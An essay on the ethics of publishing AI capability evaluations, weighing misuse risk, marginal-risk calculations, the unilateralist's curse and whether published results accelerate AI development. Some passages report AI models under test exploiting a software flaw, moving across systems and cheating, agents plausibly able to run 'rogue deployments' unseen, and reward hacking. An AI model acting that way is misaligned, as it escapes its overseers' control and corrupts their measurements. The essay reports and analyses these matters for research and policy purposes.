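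The finding may not carry over to biology. The experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI judged it weak at inventing biological threats, although it was much newer than the three models in this study. A list of worrying possibilities from pandemic specialists is probably still more useful to an attacker than one from a chatbot.

### Benchmarks as training targets

A benchmark provides a way to score a model's attempts at a task, and anyone with those scores can use them to improve the model. The model writes many answers to each question, the scorer grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with the highest scores. Developers use this method for mathematics and coding, and an attacker with an open-weight model could use it with a test of a harmful skill.

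A scorer helps even someone who does no training, because it can pick out the best of many drafts. If each draft has a probability *p* of being good enough, the chance that at least one of *n* independent drafts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each draft has a 5% chance *p* of succeeding, a single draft will usually fail, but at least one of 50 will succeed about 92% of the time. To find it, an attacker without a scorer must read all 50 and know what to look for.

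In 2019, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the team filtered Grover's articles through a detector, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. A detector meant for defence could therefore also be used to select better forgeries, although the detector could recover if the team trained it on many of the new articles.

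Publishing an automatic judge that works on new material is riskier than publishing an answer key, which marks only the questions it was written for. The detector, for example, could mark any article. A model trained on the 20 virus items, however, might memorise the answers and be no better at a new problem. Maple and colleagues published their scoring rubric but kept the instructions and decision thresholds of their automatic judges for authorised reviewers.

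The attacker also needs a capable open-weight model, computing power and some skill in training. Building a comparable benchmark independently would be expensive in biology, where experts have to write and check the answers, but cheap in fraud, where the attacker can score the model by victims' replies.

Li and colleagues anticipated this use of their work. The licence for their most misleading arguments forbids using them to train persuasion systems for real users without an independent safety review. Companies with lawyers will probably respect the licence, but it gives criminals no reason to comply.

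### How the fields differ

In biology, a lack of knowledge can stop an attacker. For each kind of hazard, Maple and colleagues considered whether attackers are mainly short of information or of material resources. They closely scrutinized the category that covers weapons of mass destruction because its worst outcomes are catastrophic, hard to contain and "gated by specialized knowledge". Publishing the missing knowledge removes that obstacle, but it helps an attacker much less if what they lack is materials.

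Defenders often gain little from the same knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so learning how to make one does not show anybody how to stop it. This applies more to the answers to the virus questions than to the score, which might prompt a developer to strengthen its safeguards.

Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they normally warn the company that makes it, allow time for a repair and then publish. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as coordinated disclosure. Other defenders learn from the publication what to fix and how urgently, but attackers can learn about the flaw too and may use it before defenders have fixed it. The paper cites a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers had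 used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

A company can patch a reported software flaw, but it can't patch the fact that a model is good at hacking. Defenders can, however, run the same model on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds. An attacker may also learn less from a capability score than it appears. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a full risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A benchmark covers only the first step and part of the second.

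The publishing norms of software security do not transfer easily to other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He had followed the norms of his own field, where repairs are quick and cheap, but the only complete fix for the locks was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

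The weaknesses that persuasion and fraud exploit, like those in locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. In a case that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch and few people would want to give up. Automatic detection might require a company to monitor calls, and would sometimes flag real callers. Defenders therefore gain less from a published finding about persuasion than from one about a software flaw. But attackers may also gain little, because many people can already write convincing lies.

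The risk from publishing evaluations of ordinary office work is mostly theoretical. A fraudster who reads that one assistant handles spreadsheets best saves a few hours, as any other customer would. Programming is an exception, because a model that is good at finding mistakes in code may also be good at exploiting them.

### "Attackers can test the models themselves"

People who favour publication often reply that attackers can try the models themselves. If a criminal can find the best model in an afternoon, a published ranking saves them only that afternoon. This reply is strong for many of the tests discussed so far, because it takes no special skill to ask ten chatbots for a scam email or to see which of them refuse.

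A published ranking of models helps an attacker more when the models are harder to test. Suppose an attacker wants to choose the best of ten models. A reliable ranking saves ten hours if each test takes an hour. If each test takes a month in a laboratory, the ranking saves ten months of work and the materials, and the attacker avoids the risk of being discovered while testing.

Running a test is often easier than judging the result. An attacker can see at once whether a program broke into a computer or a model refused a request, but someone without training in biology who asks a model how to grow a virus can't tell whether the answer is right. The laypeople who rated all three chatbots favourably on medical questions had much the same problem.

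Controlled studies with human participants are the clearest exception to the argument that attackers could learn the same things by testing a model themselves. A lone attacker can ask a model for a protocol, as novices did in the AI Security Institute's virus study, but without expert judges and a comparison group, they would not learn whether the protocol was sound or whether the model had helped. They can learn from the published result that people like them can succeed, which might persuade them to continue after several failures.

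Some studies are harder for an honest researcher to run than for a criminal. A university that studies scam messages must recruit volunteers, protect them from harm and explain the study to them afterwards, while a fraudster can send ten thousand messages and count the payments. A propagandist would find it harder to test political persuasion this way, because they can't easily observe whether readers have changed their minds.

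The difficulty of elicitation also limits the reply, because an attacker who tries a model only in its simplest set-up may underestimate what it can do. Specialists have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. A paper that demonstrates the capability shows everyone that the model has it, including people who had tried to elicit it and given up.

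Finally, the reply that attackers could run the tests themselves often assumes a highly capable attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe object to this assumption in the debate about disinformation, where people argued that governments could do the research themselves. That may be true of some governments, but many wrongdoers are less capable, and a publication can help them most. Anyone who makes the reply should say which attackers they mean and how those attackers would judge the results of their own tests.

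### The missing case

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a published capability evaluation helped someone cause harm, but such a case could easily have gone unnoticed. Criminals don't usually disclose what they read, and an investigator who finds a model on a suspect's computer has little reason to ask how the suspect chose it.

The known cases of misuse do not show that published evaluations helped the people involved. The OECD summary describes criminals who prefer models without safeguards, but it does not link their choice to any published test. CBS News' report on the scientists whom Anthropic blocked also mentions no evaluation that guided them.

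Running an evaluation can also cause harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an incident in which, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, models under test exploited an unknown software flaw, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. Keeping the results private would not have prevented this harm.

The lack of a documented case is mildly reassuring about common crimes such as fraud, where an effect would have had many chances to appear. It is almost no evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack were 2% a year, and publishing evaluations doubled it to 4%. The probability of three years without an attack would be 94% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one, so three such years would be only weak evidence that publication had not raised the risk.

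## Weighing the added risk against the benefit

Evaluators have to decide what to publish before anyone knows whether a finding will help an attacker, so they must estimate the added risk, often called marginal risk. This is the harm expected with the publication minus the harm expected without it. If criminals would have sent a million scam emails anyway, the added risk of a paper about chatbots and fraud is the harm from any emails beyond that million, plus the extra harm from any that deceive more people because of the paper.

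The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same idea to models. Its voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cover "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". For each way someone might misuse a model, NIST asks developers to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, measured against what attackers can already do with other tools. It also asks them to consider remaining obstacles, such as access to materials, and how well society could defend itself.

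These guidelines are still a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, this second version followed comments from more than 70 experts and puts more emphasis on marginal risk than the first. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists their status as "processing consultation" since March 2025. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will accept them until 22 February 2027.

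An evaluator can borrow NIST's method but has to apply it to the risk added by the paper rather than by the model. Once a company has released a model, attackers can use it whether or not anyone writes about it, so a paper that reports the model's score may add almost no risk even if the model adds a great deal. A paper can also add risk when the model adds little. The answers to the 20 virus questions in the university group's protocol test, for example, would be just as useful to an attacker if every model had failed the test.

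### What would have happened anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard the argument that a paper adds no risk because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five groups hold the same dangerous result and each expects the others to publish, all five can publish believing they add no risk, although the result would have stayed private if they had all held back.

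Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They have a point about small additions, because ten of them can add up to a lot. But the rule goes too far if it covers facts that anyone can already look up. The university group cannot remove a method for copying DNA from the textbooks, and if it ignored the textbooks when judging risk, it would have to withhold its 180 everyday items for no gain in safety. A sensible baseline includes what is already public and leaves out what other researchers might publish later.

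### The calculation

With the baseline settled, the evaluator can compare the added risk with the benefit:

$$\text{net value} = (b \times C) - (m \times H)$$

Here *b* is the fall in the chance of a bad deployment, *C* is what a bad deployment costs, *m* is the rise in the chance of successful misuse, and *H* is the harm such misuse would do. Suppose that a bad deployment costs 100 units and a successful misuse does 1,000 units of harm. The university group makes these estimates for its protocol test (all of them invented):

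| Release | Benefit | Added risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 2% × 100 = 2 | 0.01% × 1,000 = 0.1 | +1.9 |
| Full item set | 0.2% × 100 = 0.2 | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | −0.8 |

The second row counts only what the items add once the score is public. The items have a smaller benefit than the score because few hospitals will read 200 questions about laboratory protocols, and they add more risk because they contain corrected steps for growing viruses. On these figures, the group should publish the score and restrict the items. The items' benefit would equal their added risk if they raised the chance of misuse by 0.02 percentage points, since 0.02% of 1,000 is 0.2.

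The group should weigh the score and the items separately. Publishing the score alone has a net value of 1.9, while publishing both has a net value of 1.1 (a benefit of 2.2 minus an added risk of 1.1). A group that weighed only the whole package would miss the better option, because the package's benefit exceeds its added risk and so it seems worth publishing.

Either change in probability can be negative. If a score misleads hospitals into trusting a bad model, *b* falls below zero and publication does harm even without an attacker. If a finding helps defenders more than attackers, *m* falls below zero and publication makes misuse less likely.

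The formula also omits some benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe analyze only security, but they list several other benefits that a full decision should consider, including scientific progress, economic growth and better public oversight of research. An evaluator who thinks these matter in a particular case can add a term for them, and should state its size.

### When the inputs are guesses

The 0.1% in the example is hard to estimate directly, so the group might break it into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus finds the items, and a 20% chance that this person has the laboratory and skill to use them. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that they could not have learned the answers elsewhere, and a 10% chance that the answers turn a failed attempt into a successful attack. Multiplying these gives 0.1%.

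Small errors in the four guesses compound into a large one. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the true figure is about 0.006%, the added risk is 0.06 units, and the group should publish the items. If all four are half what they should be, the true figure is 1.6% and the added risk is 16 units, or 80 times the benefit.

Engineers have used this kind of breakdown for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events and gave each a probability. It suits reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. No such list exists for general-purpose AI, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state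 of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what that is. One framework they describe gives bands of risk instead of single figures and records the assumptions behind each. An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by writing "between 0.006% and 1.6%" instead of "0.1%", so that readers can see how uncertain the estimate is.

Experiments don't always narrow the range of estimates. CSIS contrasts the AI Security Institute's study, in which models helped novices write virus protocols, with a laboratory trial of 153 participants. The trial found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. A group that relied on the first study would conclude that written advice makes a large difference, while one that relied on the second might put it near zero. The studies measured different things, because writing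 a protocol is only one step towards carrying it out. The trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and its models are now old.

The evaluator should calculate the added risk from the average rise in the chance of misuse, not the most likely rise, because a small chance of a very bad result can account for most of the average. Suppose the group thinks the items would most likely raise the chance of misuse by 0.01 percentage points but sees a one-in-ten chance that the rise would be a full percentage point. Using the most likely figure, the added risk is 0.1 units and the group should publish. But the average rise is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109 percentage points, which makes the added risk 1.09 units, more than five times the benefit.

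The harm figure is also open to challenge, because a ratio of ten to one looks far too low when a laboratory that misreads its tests may injure dozens of patients and an engineered epidemic could kill millions. The case for publishing the score holds until *H* reaches 20,000 units, or 200 times the harm of a bad deployment. But anyone who raises *H* to the scale of an epidemic should also lower *m*, because so few people could cause one. Multiplying *m* by the number of similar papers gives a quick check on its size. If a hundred papers a year each raised the chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.01 percentage points, they would add a full percentage point every year, which is hard to believe of a hundred test scores.

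The benefit depends on how many readers the group counts. If 100 units is the loss to one hospital, and six hospitals would each use the items in the same way, the benefit rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and exceeds the added risk of 1.

### When knowledge helps attackers more

The sign of *m* depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge. Defenders gain from a warning only if a fix exists, enough people work on it, and it reaches everyone at risk without too great a burden.

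Knowledge can also help attackers without helping defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium did not help anyone build a better bunker. The answers to the virus questions are also this kind of knowledge, but the score is not.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, judged by security alone, publishing does more harm than good for a significant fraction of AI research. They think this is more common in AI than in computer security, mainly because social habits are harder to fix than software. Their 2020 paper is mainly about new techniques and models, which give people abilities they didn't have before. An evaluation of a released model reports an ability that its users already have, so the conclusion applies only weakly to publishing scores. It applies more strongly to publishing test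 items that contain new expert knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a paper only by what people can do with it now. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. One objection was that the model's output was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign. Later models were already becoming easier to steer when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Evaluators face the same problem with test items that stay public for years. A set of questions about viruses that is useless for training today's open-weight models may be useful for training those of 2028.

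### Three rules for the decision

The calculation above uses the rule of expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A major strength of this rule is that it counts the people harmed by withholding results. A patient who receives a false result because a hospital never saw the score is as real as the victim of an attack, but harder to identify and easier to overlook. The rule also produces the best total over many decisions, provided the estimates are right on average. When the estimates are little more than guesses, the calculation can make them seem more reliable than they are.

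A precautionary rule bases the decision on the worst realistic harm and gives little or no weight to how likely it is. The case for it is strongest when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the harm is irreversible. Publication is also irreversible, since a group can release withheld items later but cannot take them back once they are out. Some areas of law go further. Jackson and colleagues describe treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as resting on the view that some risks are categorically intolerable, so states must prohibit them instead of managing them.

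Precaution clearly supports restricting the items in the protocol test. Whether it also supports withholding the score depends on what counts as "realistic". If the group can imagine an attacker who reads the score, downloads the open-weight model and succeeds as a result, a strict precautionary rule would withhold the score too, because 1,000 units of harm is worse than 100. The rule would then block a release whose expected benefit is 20 times its added risk. The same rule can also count against secrecy, because a regulator who never learns what a model can do may fail to act until someone has used it.

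NIST's draft contains a milder form of precaution, the margin of safety, in which developers leave a buffer between the risk they estimate and the risk they will accept. They make the buffer larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. An evaluator could apply this by multiplying the added risk by ten. The score still passes, with a benefit of 2 against a risk of 1, and the items fail by more than before. The multiplier is a matter of judgement, but it is visible, so a critic can propose another.

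The draft is less consistent about disclosure itself. It tells developers to publish as much about their evaluations "as can be disclosed without introducing risks to public safety". Taken literally, that would forbid any added risk, even the 0.1 units attached to the score. But a footnote about sensitive descriptions of threats tells developers to weigh the risks of sharing against the benefits of transparency. The footnote's approach is more workable because publishing almost any finding about a dangerous capability carries some risk.

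Under a presumption of openness, the evaluator publishes unless whoever wants a restriction can justify it. The best argument for this presumption is that it guards against self-serving claims and undetected mistakes. A developer may call an embarrassing result dangerous, and outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the result. Critics can point out a mistaken decision to publish, but a mistaken decision to withhold may never come to light. The presumption also protects the diffuse benefits that are missing from the formula.

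Under this rule, the group publishes the score and the 180 everyday items. Anyone who wants to withhold the 20 virus items has to explain how they would help an attacker, and can do so because they contain corrected steps that experts wrote and that are not available online. It is harder to decide how much proof to require. If the group requires a documented case of harm, it can't restrict anything until harm has already happened. A full explanation of the danger may also reveal the dangerous information, so the person who wants the restriction may have to make the case in private.

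| Rule | Aggregate score | Full item set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Publish | Restrict |
| Precaution | Withhold, if an attack that depends on the score is realistic | Restrict |
| Presumption of openness | Publish | Publish, except for items someone can show to be dangerous |

The three rules give the same answer for most evaluations. A test of how well models fill in spreadsheets has no realistic catastrophic use, so even the precautionary rule allows its release. The presumption of openness is the most practical rule for such work because evaluators can skip a calculation that would nearly always favor publication. Expected value with a margin of safety is better for dangerous-capability evaluations, since it gives weight to severe harm while still counting the benefits lost by withholding results. Pure precaution is best kept for the narrow class of details that could contribute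 directly to mass casualties, where publication usually has little benefit.

### Responsibility for what other people do

All three rules require the publisher to consider harm done by an attacker. A publisher might object that the attacker made a free choice and that the finding was true. English criminal law gives this objection some support, because a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the chain of causation between the first person's act and the harm.

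If the objection is right, the group should count only part of the misuse harm. This could change the decision, because if the group counts less than a fifth of the harm, the added risk of the items drops below 0.2 and the comparison favors publication. But the benefits also depend on other people's free choices. The hospital manager who reads the score and rejects a bad model acts as freely as the attacker. If the group discounts the harm because the attacker chose freely, it should discount the benefit by the same fraction, which would leave the decision unchanged.

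A better version of the objection is that the attacker deserves the blame because the attacker does something wicked and the manager does not. That is true, and it matters for punishment and reproach. It matters less for deciding what to publish, because the victims suffer the same harm whoever is to blame. Blaming one person also doesn't make another less blameworthy. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend has done wrong, and the friend is no less guilty of drunk driving.

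The publisher's responsibility depends on how foreseeable and specific the help to an attacker is. A chemistry teacher is not complicit in a poisoning because a former pupil learned about toxins in class. The teacher's position would be very different if the pupil had asked how to poison a named person and the teacher had answered. Publishing most scores is like teaching the ordinary lesson. Publishing the 20 virus answers falls somewhere in between, since the group knows of no particular attacker but can easily see what one would do with them. The purpose of the publication also matters, but good intentions do not excuse a group that never considered the risk.

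It also matters who else could prevent the harm. In its response to NIST's guidelines, the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, objected to making developers "micromanage" what others do with their models and wanted each party to "focus on risks that it is best placed to mitigate". The comment was about models, but the principle is reasonable for findings too. Under it, an evaluator doesn't have to police hospitals, which have their own duties to patients. But the evaluator remains responsible for the virus answers, because the evaluator is the last person who can keep them private and nobody can recall them after publication.

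### Five groups with the same finding

So far the university group has decided alone. Suppose instead that five groups have each written the same 20 virus items, that publishing them would do more harm than good, and that each group has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 33%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

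$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

Each group is right four times out of five, yet the items will probably be published. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any member of a group can act alone and the act affects everyone. The member most optimistic about the release then decides for everyone, and may well be mistaken.

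While OpenAI was withholding its larger GPT-2 models, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to demonstrate that withholding was futile. Their success was evidence that a capable attacker could have done the same, but the release also gave a working model to people who could not have built one. Two people were able to override a large company's caution, though it is unclear whether the release did any net harm.

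A single evaluator could respond by demanding stronger evidence of safety before publishing. But each of the five groups would have to cut its error rate from 20% to about 4% to lower the chance of a mistaken release from 67% to 20%. Few groups could judge that accurately, so finding out what the other groups think is more useful.

Suppose that harmful and safe releases are equally common, and that each group judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time. A group that judges its items safe should put the chance that they are harmful at 20%. If it learns that one other group judged the same items harmful, the two opinions cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. If all four other groups judged them harmful, the chance is above 98%. The university group should therefore ask colleagues with similar results whether they have withheld anything and why, and if it alone favours publication, it should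 doubt its own reasoning. Silence alone is weak evidence that the other groups saw a danger, because they may have lost interest, run out of money or never finished the work.

The 67% figure holds only if the groups' errors are independent. Groups that read the same papers and consult the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 20%. Asking colleagues would then also be less useful, because four who share an assumption provide little more evidence than one. The argument also doesn't apply once the finding is public, because if the first group has published all the items, the fifth protects nobody by withholding them.

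Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five partner institutions must all approve a safe and useful paper, any one of them can block it by mistake. When each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the paper harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 67%. An evaluator who needs permission from many cautious parties should worry about publishing too little.

The argument also assumes that the other groups are trying to answer the same question honestly. If four of the five are developers whose products did badly on the test, their agreement that the results are too dangerous to publish is poor evidence of danger. An evaluator in that position should also ask people who have nothing to lose from publication, such as biosecurity specialists who do not work for any of the companies.

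## Whether publishing results speeds up AI development

Some AI safety researchers worry that published evaluations help developers build more powerful models sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Unlike worries about misuse, this one also applies to tests of harmless skills, including the 180 everyday items in the university group's protocol test.

A high score may persuade investors to spend more on AI, and a detailed account of where models fail shows researchers what to fix. A widely followed benchmark also gives companies a score to compete on. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of research on safety benchmarks, repeats the adage that "for better or worse, benchmarks shape a field". Faster progress also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so it is harmful only if society needs the extra time to prepare.

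### What ARC Evals removed in 2023

The best-documented decision on this question comes from ARC Evals, which became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. The team tested whether language models could work as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by choosing and taking one step at a time. In August 2023 it published a paper on agents built from models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses from its paper. It invited safety researchers to ask for access and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. The paper also gave the number of agents that completed each task instead of each model's results, which made it harder for companies to compete on the test.

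ARC Evals had a specific reason to worry that publishing its results could speed up AI development. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described some of ARC Evals' earlier tests, and Toran Bruce Richards told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him. Richards created Auto-GPT, a popular program that made a language model pursue a goal step by step. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for such systems, had started earlier and independently.

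Removing transcripts would not have prevented Auto-GPT, because Richards was inspired by a short description in another organisation's document. That description is closer to what Bostrom calls an "idea hazard" than to a "data hazard". ARC Evals and OpenAI would have had to say nothing about the tests to keep the idea from him.

ARC Evals was unsure that its redactions were right. It guessed that a fuller paper would have reduced risk overall and done little to advance dangerous capabilities, and that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so the team chose to "err on the side of caution for the time being". This was a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, and it had relatively little downside because the team could still publish the material later.

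### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who ran the team's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, wanted the team to share more. At the team's request, he explained his own view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He favoured publishing tasks, results and frank accounts of what agents did well and badly, and would also have included small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

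Christiano had helped start the team, so he was not a neutral judge of its work. He was also writing mainly about the risk that AI systems escape human control. His argument therefore can't justify publishing the 20 virus items, whose main danger is misuse.

The argument is that people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do. A published evaluation therefore mostly informs people outside the field, and the people doing the most to advance the technology learn less from it than anyone else.

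He then compared how policy and investment respond to this information. More enthusiasm would have a diminishing effect on investment, because many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could and were running short of computing power and trained scientists. Policy in governments and AI companies seemed to him to depend more on clear evidence and agreement. For example, a company that underestimates its model's capabilities may spend too little on protecting it from theft.

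Christiano also thought that some of the time gained now would be lost later. Companies in 2023 were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, cheap ways to improve agents would accumulate until somebody used them all in a rush. Making some of these improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

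He valued time later more highly, because researchers would then have more dangerous systems to study and governments would pay more attention. If *r* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of speeding up by one day is

$$rv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that *v* was about 2 for technical research. At that value, the gain and loss cancel out if half a day is given back. If 0.9 days are given back, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 days, and if none is given back, it loses a full day. He thought *v* was higher for policy, which would make a net gain more likely.

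A footnote to the essay limits this argument. If everything in AI moved forward by one day, powerful systems would arrive one day earlier, so *r* must average 0 across all kinds of progress. It is positive only for neglected areas and negative for areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents may have been neglected in 2023, but they are now central to the industry's plans, so the half-day figure is not a reliable estimate today.

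Christiano made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. Even if his lower figure were five times too high, the benefits would still equal the harm. But he had measured neither, and his estimate of the benefits rested on his belief that better understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". The guess reflects his confidence and shouldn't be used as data.

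He also believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested a similar claim before funding new measurements of what language models can do. For her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing extreme risks from AI, and 30 replied. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were larger. Eleven were positive about the funding, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

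This is good evidence that the funding did not go against the views of Cotra's field. It is weaker evidence about publication, because she asked about funding measurements, not releasing transcripts. Over a third of respondents felt torn or found the question complicated. Cotra also disclosed that she is married to Christiano, who was among the respondents.

### Were agents a safe kind of AI to speed up?

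Christiano was not very worried about speeding up the development of agents, partly because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like Auto-GPT divides a job into steps that people can understand, and at each step the model does roughly what it predicts a person would approve of. This lets developers get more out of a weaker model and see what the system is doing.

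Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, disputed this in the replies to Christiano's essay. He expected companies to train agents end to end, which means rewarding the whole system for finishing a complicated task, regardless of the steps it takes. Such training puts less pressure on the agent to work in steps that people can follow. Christiano replied that this kind of training would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked.

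Habryka's forecast has held up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. Computers can check these results in both fields.

Agents have also become harder to inspect. Models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, much as Christiano hoped, but some companies hide that reasoning from outsiders. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours that hiding it makes models harder to evaluate well. When evaluators could read all of a model's reasoning, they had little reason to fear that it was secretly planning to underperform.

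Agents have not been especially well behaved either. Christiano thought they might become as useful as people before any serious "reward hacking", or cheating to get a high score. That is hard to reconcile with the incident CSIS described, in which models under test broke into other systems and cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents used inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

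Christiano told his critics that people could support publication either because they liked this kind of agent or because they valued knowledge of capabilities, and that either reason was enough. These developments remove only the first reason. Habryka himself thought sharing was probably still good. Knowledge of capabilities may even be more valuable if agents are less safe than Christiano expected, but improvements in agent design are now harder to justify as a harmless by-product of an evaluation.

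### The graph that investors read

METR's best-known result is a graph of AI models' "time horizons". A model has a time horizon of one hour, for example, if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person an hour. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the graph has reached newspapers, governments and investors.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who contributed a task to METR's test, makes the strongest case that this publicity has done harm. In January 2026 two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's data and wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The essay argues that METR's graph has probably brought more money into AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another.

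Sequoia's article shows a gap in Christiano's argument that publication mainly informs outsiders. He had policymakers in mind, but investors are outsiders too. The article doesn't show how much investment followed, and Sequoia's partners may have already wanted to invest and used the graph as a convenient illustration.

The essay also compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a schedule and invested enough to keep up with it. If AI companies treat METR's trend the same way, their investment could help make the forecast come true, even if nobody trains a model on METR's tasks.

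One reply is that METR released the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have caused the progress it first recorded. That is correct, but the graph could still have affected later progress. The reply's other point is that AI improves with computing power and data according to regularities that don't depend on anyone's will. But companies choose how much computing power to buy, and they need investors to pay for it.

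The essay concedes that governments also seem to learn from such evidence. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, according to METR, but it concerned incidents involving AI agents rather than a graph of their abilities. Christiano had allowed for this when he wrote that information about capabilities would be an extremely important driver of policy unless there were major "warning shots". There is still no good measure of whether published evaluations have influenced policy more than investment, but the Sequoia example suggests the difference is smaller than he supposed.

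Better information also helps only if someone can act on it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no view either way in Cotra's survey. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding once dangerous capabilities arrived. OpenAI did slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, but it was responding to its own private tests, so the case doesn't resolve Soares's doubt about publication.

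These objections apply far more to METR's graph than to most evaluations. Investors have many other signs that AI is improving, including the products themselves, and few will change their plans because a model scored 62% on a test of laboratory protocols. The university group can reasonably treat the acceleration caused by its score as close to zero. Acceleration deserves more weight when an evaluation is likely to become an industry-wide measure of progress, or when it comes with new techniques for making agents work better.

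### How METR's practice has changed

METR now publishes much more than ARC Evals did. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR's agent software is public and that METR eventually publishes much of its work on methods, tasks and infrastructure. Its strictest secrecy applies to unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may know about such a model's abilities, and they refer to it by a codename.

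METR also reports regularly on models that are already public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. This kind of information worried ARC Evals' reviewers in 2023. METR now describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI.

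Outsiders have used the published data to correct the impression that the graph gives. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A reader who sees only a straight line on the graph would miss this difference.

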